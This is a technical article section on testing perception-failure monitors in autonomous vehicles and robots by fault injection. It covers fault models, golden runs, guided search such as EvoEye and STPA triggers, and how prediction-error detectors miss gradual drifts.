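Some timing faults also depend on the computer that runs the software. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) therefore ran the driving software on the kind of embedded computer a vehicle might carry, connected to a simulated world. Overtaking succeeded in 97 per cent of runs when 1 per cent of camera frames were dropped, but in only 55 per cent when 10 per cent were dropped. Following another vehicle still succeeded in 94 per cent of runs at the higher drop rate.

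Writing such tests by hand takes time, so Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to turn an ordinary scenario and a fault specification into a runnable test. They estimate that this makes preparation 72 times faster. In the hardest case, where 10 per cent of frames were dropped, the generated tests were somewhat milder, and overtaking succeeded in 62 per cent of runs.

A corrupted image can affect monitors that read the image, the network's internals or the object list. But if the camera feed splits into one branch for the object detector and another for the monitor, the tester has to inject the fault before the split. Otherwise the monitor keeps receiving clean images.

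### Corrupting the inside of the network

The tester can inject faults inside the network by changing weights or flipping single bits during the computation. Yuan and Kurdahi flipped bits in the registers of the processor and the graphics chip and let the errors spread through the later calculations. This requires access to the software and hardware, and the simulator still has to render the images.

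Bit flips are a realistic model of damaged or disturbed hardware but a poor one of gaps in training, such as the blindness to red cars described earlier, because a network with such a gap computes exactly what it learned. To imitate a gap, a tester could train a second copy of the network on data without red cars and use it in the test.

A fault inside the network leaves the camera image clean, so a monitor that reads only the image cannot detect it. That monitor would also miss a bit flip in a real car, so the missed detection in simulation is a valid result. A monitor that reads the network's internals can detect the fault only if it reads the corrupted layer or a later one.

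### Editing the perception output

The method that takes the least compute bypasses sensors and perception networks. The simulator already has a list of every object and its position, so the tester deletes an object or changes its position and passes the edited list to the planner. This gives exact control over the perception error and needs no rendered images.

The table below shows which faults can reach which monitors. A "yes" means only that the fault changes something the monitor reads. Testing is still needed to determine whether the monitor then fires.

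| Fault injected into | Monitor reads the camera image | Monitor reads the network's internals | Monitor compares the object list with a prediction | Monitor compares the camera's objects with lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scene | Yes | Yes | If the list or the motion changes | If the two sensors no longer agree |
| Camera data | Yes, if injected before the feed splits | Yes | If the list changes | If the camera's objects change |
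| Inside the camera network | No | At the corrupted layer or later | If the list changes | If the camera's objects change |
| Object list | No | No | Yes | Only if it reads the edited list |

The bottom row is the most likely to mislead. When a tester deletes a pedestrian from the object list, the camera image still shows the pedestrian clearly and the network still detects them. A monitor that reads images therefore receives the same input as it would without the fault. Whether or not it raises an alarm, the result is no evidence of how well it detects the fault, so the tester should not count the lack of an alarm as a miss.

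The deletion usually stands in for some cause, such as fog or a dirty lens, that would have been visible in the image. If the tester had injected that cause instead, the same monitor might have fired at once. The exception is a fault that arises after perception, such as a lost message between two programs, because the image would then be clean in a real car too.

Comparing several kinds of monitor on edited object lists will favour those that read the list. For a fair comparison, the tester has to inject the fault upstream of every monitor, in the scene or the sensor data.

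### Six faults in the object list

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on edited object lists. A "hallucination" here is any false picture of the surroundings that perception passes to the planner. In the simulation, a self-driving car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights. It looks for a gap between five other vehicles that have right of way and approach at up to 54 km/h.

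The researchers collected 18,356 valid runs, 8,695 without injection and 9,661 with it. Because perception worked directly from the simulator's vehicle positions, a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory was enough. The table gives the odds of a collision (the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without) relative to the runs without injection.

| Fault | What changes in the object list | Relative odds of a collision |
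|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One chosen vehicle disappears | 5.20 |
| Blind region | All vehicles in a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide disappear | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Vehicles appear rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
| Phantom | A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Latency | The list arrives about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | Distances to the intersection are wrong by a fixed percentage | 1.46 (could be chance) |

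Without injection, the odds of a collision were about one in a hundred, so most runs ended without a crash even when vehicles were missed. The details of a fault often mattered more than its type. When the missed or phantom vehicle was the first of the five, the odds rose sixfold, but when it was the third, they fell to a quarter of the baseline. A 25-degree rotation to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while rotations to the left had no clear effect. The traffic came from the left, so these results are specific to this intersection.

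Nascimento and colleagues also report that injection reduced the average minimum distance to other vehicles from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. The faults seem unlikely to have caused this drop. Each condition had an activation probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent. For "permanent" faults, the program used this probability only once, at the start of the run, to decide whether to inject a fault at all. With roughly equal numbers of runs at each probability, only about 18 per cent of these runs would have contained a fault.

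The average distance over all the permanent-fault runs was 1.73 metres below the baseline. If the runs in which no fault occurred had matched the baseline, the runs with faults would have had to average about 9.5 metres below it, which is impossible because the baseline was only 8.62 metres. Something besides the faults must have differed between the permanent-fault runs and the baseline runs. The collision figures are more convincing, because the odds of a collision rose steadily with the activation probability, reaching 8.53 times the baseline at 50 per cent.

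The experiment measures driving outcomes without a monitor, so it does not show whether any alarm would have come in time. It can help a tester decide which faults are dangerous enough to include in a test of alarms. It also shows why such a test must log whether each fault was activated. A perfect detector would fire in only 18 per cent of the permanent-fault runs, and a tester who treated all of them as faulted would record the rest as missed alarms. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many faults were activated.

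### Perception error models

Faults chosen by hand may look nothing like the mistakes of a real perception system. A perception error model imitates those mistakes. It takes the true list of objects W and returns a perceived list W̃, which in Piazzoni and colleagues' notation is

W̃ = W + E

where E is the error. The model replaces both the sensors and the networks, so the simulator doesn't have to render anything.

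To build a model of perception errors, Piazzoni and colleagues ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded street scenes in which people had labelled the objects. They matched each labelled object to a perceived one at most 10 metres away and recorded the difference. Because perception is worse for distant or half-hidden objects, they grouped the objects by distance and direction from the car and by four levels of visibility. For each combination, they estimated how often objects went undetected and how far off the reported positions were.

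Real detection failures tend to come in runs, because whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame is usually still there in the next. The model reproduces this with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each object is either detected or missed, and the data supply the probability of each change:

P(next state is l, given present state k) = (number of changes from k to l) / (number of times the object was in k)

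An earlier study, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), used the same kind of two-state chain with probabilities set by hand.

Two fault models with the same miss rate can affect a surprise detector very differently if misses are independent in one and tend to persist in the other. If perception misses an object in 10 per cent of frames and the misses are independent, a gap that has just begun has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, chance of lasting at least three frames. If a missed object instead stays missed in the next frame with a probability of 0.8, and the overall miss rate is still 10 per cent, that chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. A detector that fires only after three missing frames in a row would hardly ever fire in the first case but would fire often in the second.

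The way position errors change over time is less realistic in this model. Within a zone, the model draws a new error for every frame around a fixed average, so the reported position jitters from frame to frame and never drifts. A prediction-error detector can easily pick up this jitter. Piazzoni and colleagues mention two models by other groups, one based on an autoregressive Markov model and one on a generative neural network, in which position and size errors also depend on earlier errors.

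Their model also cannot produce phantom objects, because it only modifies true ones. For each true object, it decides whether perception detects it and, if so, shifts its position. Nascimento and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for adding phantoms directly. A perception error model could also include phantoms, but it would need a separate process to decide where they appear, how they move and how long they last.

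In one test, a pedestrian stepped into the road ahead of the car. With the error model for a camera alone, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2 per cent of 500 runs. This never happened with the models for lidar alone or for all sensors together. With the camera model, the car detected the pedestrian about as often as with the others, but the pedestrian's estimated position was so inaccurate that the car did not predict a collision. Only deleting objects to match the measured detection rate would not have revealed this danger.

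### Building the fault model

A fault model has to specify the kind of fault, its size, when it starts, how long it lasts, how it develops, and which sensors it affects together.

Ceccarelli and Secci's catalogue of camera failures is a good starting point for choosing the kind of fault. It lists how each part of a camera (lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor) can fail and what this does to the picture. They turned most of the failures into 130 settings, applied these to street photographs, and tested six object detectors on the results. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines precision and recall into one percentage.

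How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how much the fault harmed detection. Most of the scratches and dirt made little difference, and with 500 dead pixels the worst-affected detector fell only from 88 to 84 per cent. But when the image processor failed to correct chromatic aberration, which leaves coloured fringes around objects, the four single-camera detectors fell from between 86 and 89 per cent to between 23 and 56 per cent, even at the mildest setting. A monitor that fires at a dirty lens but ignores coloured fringes would seem to work while missing the more harmful fault.

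Each fault should be tested at several levels of severity, because its effect can change abruptly. In Nascimento and colleagues' experiment, a delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Levels are not comparable across faults, though. Five different pictures of raindrops reduced one object detector's performance to between 21 and 87 per cent, depending on the size and number of the drops. The tester should therefore also record the perception error that each level causes, and concentrate the runs around the tolerance, where dangerous and harmless faults are hardest to tell apart.

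When a fault starts can determine whether it has any effect. Ceccarelli and Secci also ran 2,700 drives in CARLA, about 80 hours of simulated driving. In the faulted drives, they altered every frame from the start. Some runs on a straight road succeeded even with a completely black image, because the car drove ahead and encountered nothing in its way. Since these faults do not begin partway through a run, the runs cannot show how a detector responds to the change from good data to bad.

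*Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles* (Matos, 2025) triggers failures at five points along a route: the start, a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing and a final intersection. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly injects faulty high-level commands near decision points, to test whether a monitor detects them while the vehicle can still recover. If a detector relies on prediction, a fault that deletes an object also has to begin after the car has started tracking that object.

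A fault's duration matters as well as the share of frames it affects. At ten frames a second, a ten-second run has 100 frames. If ten of them are lost at random, a car moving at 15 m/s usually travels 1.5 metres between a lost frame and the next good one. If ten are lost in a row, it travels 15 metres between the first lost frame and the next good one. Engineers distinguish permanent faults, intermittent faults that come and go, and transient faults that happen once and pass. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit can schedule bursts, which are unbroken stretches of faulty frames.

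The course over time describes how the error changes after the onset. If the fault starts at time t₀, the error e at a later time t could be

- a step: e(t) = b
- a drift: e(t) = r · (t − t₀)
- noise: e(t) drawn afresh in every frame

where b is a fixed error and r is the speed at which the error grows. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) names random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias as the common errors of real perception systems. Hardware often degrades slowly. Possenti and colleagues describe lasers that lose power and scanners that wear out, and they note that hardware faults are typically permanent or get progressively worse.

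A fault's name may not describe how the error behaves over time. The "linear drift" fault in Nascimento and colleagues' framework multiplies each vehicle's distance to the intersection by the same factor throughout a run, so the vehicle appears to move smoothly at the wrong speed. A detector that estimates speed from those same distances would register little surprise.

The last parameter is which sensors the fault affects together. Fog degrades both cameras and lidar, and temperature changes can upset the calibration of both lidar and radar. If every injected fault affects only one sensor, that sensor's readings will differ from what the others show, which makes the test too easy for monitors that compare sensors.

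### Why sudden, loud faults flatter a detector

Sudden, large faults, such as a black image, a dead sensor or heavy noise, are the simplest to program and the easiest to detect. The next table shows two fault models for a car following another vehicle.

| Parameter | Sudden and loud | Gradual and quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Black camera image | Vehicle ahead measured as too far away |
| Size | Every pixel | Up to 3 metres |
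| Onset | After 10 seconds of steady following | After 10 seconds of steady following |
| Duration | Until the end of the run | Until the end of the run |
| Course over time | Complete from the first frame | Grows by 0.1 metres a second |
| Sensors | Camera only | Lidar and radar together |

The black image makes every object the camera was tracking disappear within a single frame, and the radar and lidar contradict it, so almost any monitor would detect the fault. The gradual fault takes 30 seconds to reach 3 metres, changing the measured distance by only a centimetre per frame at ten frames a second. In the earlier Kalman filter example with a spread of 1 metre, a sudden error of 3 metres was enough to trigger an alarm. If the same error builds up slowly, the filter adjusts its estimate to each slightly wrong measurement, so the prediction follows the error and d² may never get near the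 threshold.

Loud faults are also less informative because a car hardly needs a surprise detector to find them. Ceccarelli and Secci note that entirely black or white images are easy to detect. A check on average brightness would catch them. A tester can measure how much the surprise detector adds by running such a check alongside it. If the simple check catches 95 per cent of the faults and the surprise detector catches 97, most of the faults were too easy to be much of a test of the detector.

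The mix of injected faults can also change a detector's overall coverage. Suppose a detector catches 98 per cent of sudden faults in time but only 30 per cent of gradual ones. Its coverage is 91 per cent if the campaign injects nine sudden faults for every gradual one, but 64 per cent if it injects equal numbers. Unless the tester knows how often each kind occurs on the road, it is more useful to report the two rates separately.

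## Running the campaign with controls and searching for missed alarms

A crash or an alarm in a faulted run is by itself weak evidence that the fault caused it, because cars also crash and monitors also raise alarms when there is no fault. Much of a campaign therefore consists of runs used only for comparison.

### The order of work

The tester first tunes the monitor on data kept apart from the test, then freezes it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for robot arms controlled by neural networks, choosing thresholds on separate validation data to aim for false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs. The rate in the test may differ from such a target because the runs may differ from the tuning data, so the tester has to measure it again on the campaign's own clean runs.

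The next step is to drive the golden runs, which have no injected faults. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli, 2022) describes a campaign in which a neural network drove a car using one front camera. The car had to reach its destination within a time limit, and a collision ended the run. It drove four routes 30 times each without faults, completing 96 of the 120 runs, colliding in 19 and running out of time in 5. Thirteen of the collisions happened on a single route, so without golden runs a tester might have blamed that route's crashes on the faults.

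They then repeated the runs with a fault, using an algorithm designed to fool image classifiers to alter the camera image at every step. They kept the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's random choices, so that vehicles and pedestrians started in the same places.

| Algorithm altering the image | Completed | Collisions | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (golden runs) | 96 | 19 | 5 |
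| Spatial Transformation | 97 | 18 | 5 |
| HopSkipJump | 62 | 56 | 2 |
| NewtonFool | 20 | 99 | 1 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Two runs with the same seed can still differ, for example because messages between the simulator and the driving software arrive at slightly different times. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), the search flagged 412 test cases for unusual behaviour, but 53 of them (12.9 per cent) fell back below the threshold when the researchers repeated each case and took the median result.

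The number of repetitions needed depends on the size of the effect. If a fault raises the collision rate from 10 to 30 per cent, 30 runs with the fault and 30 without are just enough to detect it, because the difference of 20 percentage points is about twice its standard error. With five runs of each, the standard error is larger than the difference, and there is a one-in-six chance that no faulted run ends in a collision. Piazzesi and colleagues used only five repetitions per route when they corrupted the network's weights. On the hardest route, the car completed two of five runs with the smaller corruption and three of five with one ten times larger, a difference that is probably due to chance.

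During each run, the tester logs the true scene, perception's output, the monitor's score, any alarm and the state of the fault at every time step, because the final outcome can hide earlier failures. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults into simulated robot arms and found 281 runs in which the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule on the way. In one, they changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released the container in the wrong place but then finished the original task, so a log of only the final state would have recorded a success.

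### What a replayed recording cannot show

Testing a monitor by replaying a recorded drive takes few resources. The tester corrupts the recorded images, passes them to perception and checks for an alarm. But the recorded car follows the same path regardless of perception's output. In a closed-loop run, that output affects the driving. If perception misplaces the lane, the car moves sideways, and the next image shows the road from the new position. The tester can then see whether the error fades or grows, and whether the response to an alarm prevents harm.

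Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues studied the response by branching their simulated runs. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the robot's controller at regular intervals. They then ran the simulation forward several times from a saved state, with the robot either carrying on or first making a scripted recovery move. They also checked that a restored run reproduced the original when they added no randomness.

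In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a saved state from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success, by a cautious estimate. Allowing the recovery move as well raised the count to 34. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm would have left the robot with less than an even chance of saving that attempt.

The researchers also considered stopping the robot and restarting it after an alarm. The real monitors passed on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but stopping on their alarms never beat ignoring them in 15 comparisons of cost. Failures in this study only wasted time, since every failed run ended at a time limit. An alarm that prevents a car crash is worth far more, so the cost result is weak evidence about cars.

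### Clean runs and harmless faults

In a clean run, every alarm is false. The tester should also run a version in which the injection software is active but changes nothing, because the delay from intercepting every camera frame could itself set off an alarm. Tian and colleagues ran 1,600 of these "no-op" controls, each paired with a faulted run, and none produced a false report of a safety violation.

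Injecting harmless faults tests whether a monitor responds to danger or to any change in the data. Rubaiyat and colleagues found several kinds of harmless fault when they tested openpilot, using hazard analysis to time the faults. None of the 405 faults that added fog, extra brightness or blur to the camera images led to a hazard. The 557 that changed the camera's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead also led to none, because openpilot relied mainly on radar for that distance. The same change might be dangerous in a car that relied on its camera.

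### Runs with perfect perception

The planner may be the cause of a crash in a run with an injected perception fault. To check, the tester can rerun the same scenario with the simulator's true values in place of perception's output.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) compares true and estimated values for a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The tests combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 when the controllers received its true lane position and distance, but unsafe in 45 when neural networks estimated them. Since the controllers could handle every scenario with true values, the failures came from perception.

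If a scenario is unsafe even with perfect perception, an alarm about perception cannot be expected to prevent the crash, so the tester should report such scenarios separately. If a surprise detector fires during a run with perfect perception, the error must lie in the world model's prediction, as in the earlier example of the icy road.

Runs with perfect perception also give a baseline for measuring unnecessary caution. Miao and colleagues built a module that works out which true states could explain perception's output, then has the car act on the riskiest one. It made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In those 33, the car took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state sometimes lay outside the range the module considered.

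### Proof that the fault took effect

A program can request a fault that never happens, or one that happens but makes no difference. In Piazzesi and colleagues' Spatial Transformation runs, for example, the settings allowed the algorithm to shift the image by up to 80 per cent and rotate it by up to 160 degrees, yet the car drove as well as in the golden runs. It is hard to believe that a car could drive normally with an almost upside-down image, so the algorithm may have made a much smaller change. One could check this from a log of the altered images, but not from the collision counts.

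Tian and colleagues built such a check into EAST. For every run, the program looks for evidence that the requested change reached its target, such as the new position of an object or the time at which a delayed command arrived. If the evidence is missing, the run receives the verdict "invalid test". EAST was designed to test robots, but its six verdicts can also help in scoring a monitor:

| EAST verdict | What happened | How to score a monitor that stayed silent |
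|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure error | A technical failure outside the test spoiled the run | Exclude the run |
| Invalid test | Nothing confirms that the fault took effect | Exclude the run and report how many there were |
| Valid, no trigger | The fault took effect, but the robot never met the intended danger | Correct, if the monitor should flag only danger |
| Valid, ordinary failure | The robot failed its task without breaking a safety rule | Depends on the monitor's target |
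| Valid, defended | The robot met the danger and handled it safely | Correct, if the monitor should flag only danger |
| Valid, safety failure | The robot met the danger and broke a safety rule | Missed alarm |

A large share of tests can be invalid. When Tian and colleagues generated faults at random without checking whether the faults made sense for the task, only 416 of 600 attempts produced a valid test.

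Even a confirmed fault may not create the intended danger. In a separate check of 1,600 faulted runs, every fault took effect, but the robot met the danger in only 1,230, or 77 per cent. For instance, changing the timing of a handover between two arms creates no danger if the run ends before the handover.

### Keeping the fault authors away from the monitor

The people who write the faults should not know how the monitor works, because that knowledge can affect the detection rate. If they know that it checks image brightness, they may write many faults that darken the image, and the monitor will do well. They may also avoid changing the brightness if they want to embarrass the monitor's designers. Someone who designs both the monitor and its test is also likely to overlook the same failure in both. Researchers have studied this effect in checks that AI agents write for their own programs.

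Testers can draw the list of faults from hardware records, accident reports and a description of the car's task. They should finalize the list before anyone sees a result. Tian and colleagues chose every fault, random seed and the order of the tests in advance, so an early failure could not influence what they tested later.

### Random sampling and guided search

Random sampling estimates how often a monitor misses faults drawn from a stated distribution, but it may use most of its runs on faults that have no effect. Guided search uses knowledge of the system to choose more promising faults.

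Rubaiyat and colleagues guided their search with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which identifies commands that are dangerous in particular situations. For example, accelerating is dangerous when the car is close to a slower vehicle. They turned this into a trigger that injected a fault when the time gap fell below a safe limit of about two to three seconds and the car was still closing in. They compared faults injected by such triggers with faults injected at random times.

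| | STPA triggers | Random times |
|---|---|---|
| Faults planned | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults activated | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Hazards | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per activated fault | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per planned fault | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Hazards without an alert | 402 (30.5%) | 877 (53.7%) |

Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that the triggers gave better hazard coverage, which is true per activated fault. But about a third of the guided faults never started because their trigger conditions never arose, so random timing produced more hazards from the same number of planned faults. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because a guided fault lasted only while its trigger condition held, whereas a random one continued to the end of the run.

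The last row matters most for testing a monitor. The same alert system missed 31 per cent of hazards in one campaign and 54 per cent in the other, although the campaigns differed only in the timing and duration of the injected faults.

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a faster search called Bayesian fault injection. It measures the car's safety margin as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

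where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The search looks for faults that turn a positive margin into a negative or zero one. It first records a golden run. A Bayesian network, a model of how variables influence one another, then predicts how the car would move if a fault forced one variable to a wrong value. The program calculates the new margin from this prediction, and only the faults predicted to be dangerous go to the simulator.

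In one example, another vehicle on a motorway changed lanes in front of the car and cut the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault that raised the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment caused a crash, but it might have had no effect a few seconds earlier.

Simulating all 98,400 candidate faults would have taken 615 days. The search picked out 561 in under four hours, and 460 of these caused hazards when simulated. They were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 scenes. By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards.

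This contrast probably exaggerates the benefit of the search. If 460 of the 98,400 candidates are dangerous, 5,000 drawn at random from the same list should include about 23 of them. The random campaign must have used mostly milder faults, such as single flipped bits. The search also selects faults by their danger to the car, without reference to any monitor, so a tester still has to run those faults with the monitor switched on.

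Random testing can find more kinds of safety failure than a guided method, even when it covers fewer combinations of test conditions. With equal budgets, EAST's systematic selection covered all 74 possible combinations of task, robot controller and fault type, while random sampling from sensible faults covered at most 63. The random tests revealed 39 distinct patterns of safety failure, compared with 27 for EAST.

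### EvoEye's search for blind spots

A search can also target the monitor's mistakes. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) combined such a search with a monitor that learns from what the search finds. They varied the traffic around a car driven by Apollo in CARLA and relied on the errors Apollo's perception normally makes, rather than injecting faults.

The monitor, FusionMonitor, predicts whether the car will crash within three seconds. It is not a surprise detector, but the search method could also be used for one. A small neural network computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from the last ten frames of detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. This takes 6.26 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

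The search, BlindSpotEvolver, scores each scenario x by the monitor's average error:

f(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |sᵢ − yᵢ|

Here n is the number of frames, sᵢ is the risk score in frame i, and yᵢ is 1 if a crash follows within three seconds and 0 otherwise. The program picks an earlier scenario at random and then either makes a small change to it or draws a completely new one. The probability p of a small change depends on how promising the surrounding region is:

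V = ½ · (μ + 2σ) · (1 − D)
p = 0.15 + 0.70 · V

In these formulas, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of f among similar scenarios, and D rises from 0 towards 1 as the program tries more of those scenarios. With μ = 0.3, σ = 0.2 and D = 0.2, p is 0.35. When D reaches 0.8, p falls to 0.20 and the program mostly searches elsewhere. After every ten new scenarios, the program retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors, so the next round targets the new monitor's weaknesses.

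The error score f is not ideal for finding missed alarms. In the highway training data, a run lasted about 590 frames on average, and about 59 frames of each crash run fell in the last three seconds. If the monitor missed a crash by giving a risk score of 0 throughout the run, f would be only about 0.1, or somewhat more if the crash cut the run short. A safe run with a constant risk score of 0.2 would have a higher f even if it never set off an alarm. A tester interested mainly in misses could give more weight to the frames before a crash.

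Cheng and colleagues tested FusionMonitor on a highway, where other vehicles cut in, and at an intersection without protected turns. They set its threshold on safe runs so that about 5 per cent of safe frames would raise an alarm. Before any search, it flagged 47.0 per cent of the dangerous frames on the highway and 76.3 per cent at the intersection. SelfOracle, which flags camera images that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly, flagged 30.6 and 52.5 per cent. When a warning required three alarms in a row, FusionMonitor's warnings came on average 2.3 to 2.5 seconds before the crashes it detected. But 5 per cent is a high false-alarm rate, amounting to nearly 30 frames in a safe run of average length.

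They then retrained the monitor for five rounds on scenarios from three sources: random sampling, AVFuzzer (an existing program that searches for crashes) and their own search. The next table gives the percentage of dangerous frames that each version flagged. The test scenarios were a separate random sample, and the "hard" ones are the crashes in that sample that the original monitor had missed at a stricter threshold.

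| Version of the monitor | Highway, all | Highway, hard | Intersection, all | Intersection, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0 | 25.3 | 76.3 | 35.0 |
| Retrained on random scenarios | 51.2 | 28.5 | 74.5 | 41.1 |
| Retrained on AVFuzzer's scenarios | 47.0 | 31.1 | 76.8 | 44.2 |
| Retrained on EvoEye's scenarios | 53.9 | 39.8 | 77.6 | 47.4 |

EvoEye's version did best in every column, but its lead on the full test sets was small. On the highway it beat random sampling by 2.7 percentage points, while the original monitor's result had a standard deviation of 8.3 points across three trainings. The lead was larger on the hard cases, although the detection rates imply only about 16 crashes in each setting. Part of the improvement over the original monitor there is a selection effect, because the hard cases are ones on which the original did badly. Another version would tend to do better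 on them even if it were no better overall, so the version retrained on random scenarios is the fairer comparison.

### What to do with the misses a search finds

A search that finds a missed alarm gives the designers something to repair, but it does not show how often the monitor will miss in operation. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) distinguishes falsification, the search for any run that breaks a requirement, from finding the most likely failure.

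Suppose a monitor misses 80 per cent of dangerous faults in heavy fog and 2 per cent in other weather, and 1 per cent of dangerous faults occur in heavy fog. In operation, it would miss 2.8 per cent of all dangerous faults. A search that finds the weakness and spends half its runs in fog would record misses in 41 per cent of its runs, even though the monitor is the same. A search that was better at finding misses would record an even higher percentage.

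The same caution applies to Miao and colleagues' finding that 45 of 54 scenarios were unsafe. They tried many conditions to find five kinds of weather in which perception failed, then added one clear day. The car was unsafe in every bad-weather scenario and safe in every clear-weather one, so the proportion reflects their choice of five bad conditions out of six.

After the designers retrain the monitor on the misses, those cases can no longer serve as a test, because the monitor may have learned to recognise those particular runs without getting better at similar ones. Changing only the random seed helps little, since the new runs would closely resemble the old ones. The tester needs new faults, preferably including kinds the search never tried, written by people who have not seen the earlier misses. If the designers use the results to repair the monitor again, the next version needs another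 new set of faults. Retraining can also change how often the monitor raises false alarms, so each retrained version needs new clean runs too.

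## When monitors based on prediction error fire and when they stay silent

A tester can work out some missed alarms from how a monitor works, before running any simulation. This is easiest for monitors based on prediction error, because their alarm rule is often a short calculation.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s, and its perception system estimates the range (the distance to that vehicle) ten times a second. The car travels 2 metres between estimates, so the monitor predicts that each estimate will be 2 metres lower than the last. It raises an alarm after three predictions in a row are off by more than 1.5 metres. The table shows how the monitor responds to four faults, ignoring measurement noise.

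| Fault | How wrong the range becomes | Prediction error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image freezes | 2 m more in every frame | 2 m in every frame | After 0.3 s |
| The range jumps by 4 m | 4 m from then on | 4 m once, then zero | None |
| The range drifts by 0.1 m per frame | 5 m after 5 s | 0.1 m in every frame | None |
| Perception never detects the vehicle | There is no range | Nothing to compare | None |

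If the image freezes when the range reads 80 metres, the monitor predicts 78 for the next frame and gets 80. It starts each prediction from the latest estimate, so it predicts 78 again and gets 80 again. The third 2-metre error sets off the alarm. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the monitor would miss the same freeze, because each error would be only 1 metre. If the car were following another vehicle at a constant distance, a frozen image would cause no prediction error.

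A sudden 4-metre jump in the estimated range causes one large prediction error. In the next frame, the monitor predicts from the shifted estimate, so prediction and observation agree again although the range is still 4 metres too high. A delay can have the same effect. If the software suddenly starts delivering estimates from three frames earlier, the monitor registers one large error, and the range then reads 6 metres too high without causing another.

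The drift is more dangerous than its small errors suggest. If the drift starts when the true range is 141 metres, the car is 41 metres from the vehicle five seconds later, but perception reports 46. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 46 metres to stop, so if it begins to respond at that point, it will hit the vehicle at about 7 m/s unless it brakes harder.

This monitor tests whether successive estimates are consistent with each other and with the car's speed, not whether they are true. The last row of the table is the extreme case and resembles the earlier example of a system blind to red cars. Perception outputs an empty road in every frame, and because these estimates are perfectly consistent, the monitor stays silent.

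Predicting further ahead helps detect two of the silent faults, the drift and the jump. If the monitor subtracts 100 metres from the estimate made five seconds ago, the errors caused by the drift add up and set off an alarm after 1.8 seconds. The jump now sets off an alarm after three frames, because the monitor keeps comparing new estimates with ones from before the jump. But small prediction errors add up too. If the car's measurement of its own speed is off by 2 per cent, the prediction is off by 2 metres after five seconds, which is enough for a false alarm. The speed must also come from another source, such as the wheels, because a monitor that calculated it from the ranges would get a closing speed of 19 m/s during the drift.

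*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses a learned world model to predict the robot's next several states, and its monitor averages the differences between those predictions and what the robot then measures. The average stayed mostly flat in normal operation, so a simple threshold was enough to flag abnormal situations. The method assumes that the robot's controller is also unreliable wherever the world model predicts badly, because both learned from the same data.

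### How fast a drift must be to set off an alarm

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied gradual faults in four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two legs, Ant has four and Hopper has one. A learned policy controlled each robot. A separate neural network, the world model, predicted the robot's next state from its current state and action. The prediction error was the squared distance between the predicted and observed states.

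Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 were clean and gave the detectors their reference for normal error. After that, Hong added an offset g to the velocity readings, which either grew steadily or oscillated:

- linear drift: g(t) = ε · t
- periodic drift: g(t) = ε · sin(2π · 0.01 · t)

Here t is the number of steps since the fault began and ε is the intensity. Hong tried 16 intensities between 0.0001 and 0.5, with 80 runs for each combination of robot, detector setting and intensity. The periodic drift repeats every 100 steps.

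The detectors came from three families. A z-score detector smooths the prediction error over time and fires when it stays a set number of standard deviations above normal for a set number of steps. A variance detector fires when the error fluctuates unusually widely within a 50-step window. A percentile detector does no smoothing and fires when errors within a five-step window exceed the 95th or 99th percentile of errors in the clean part of the run.

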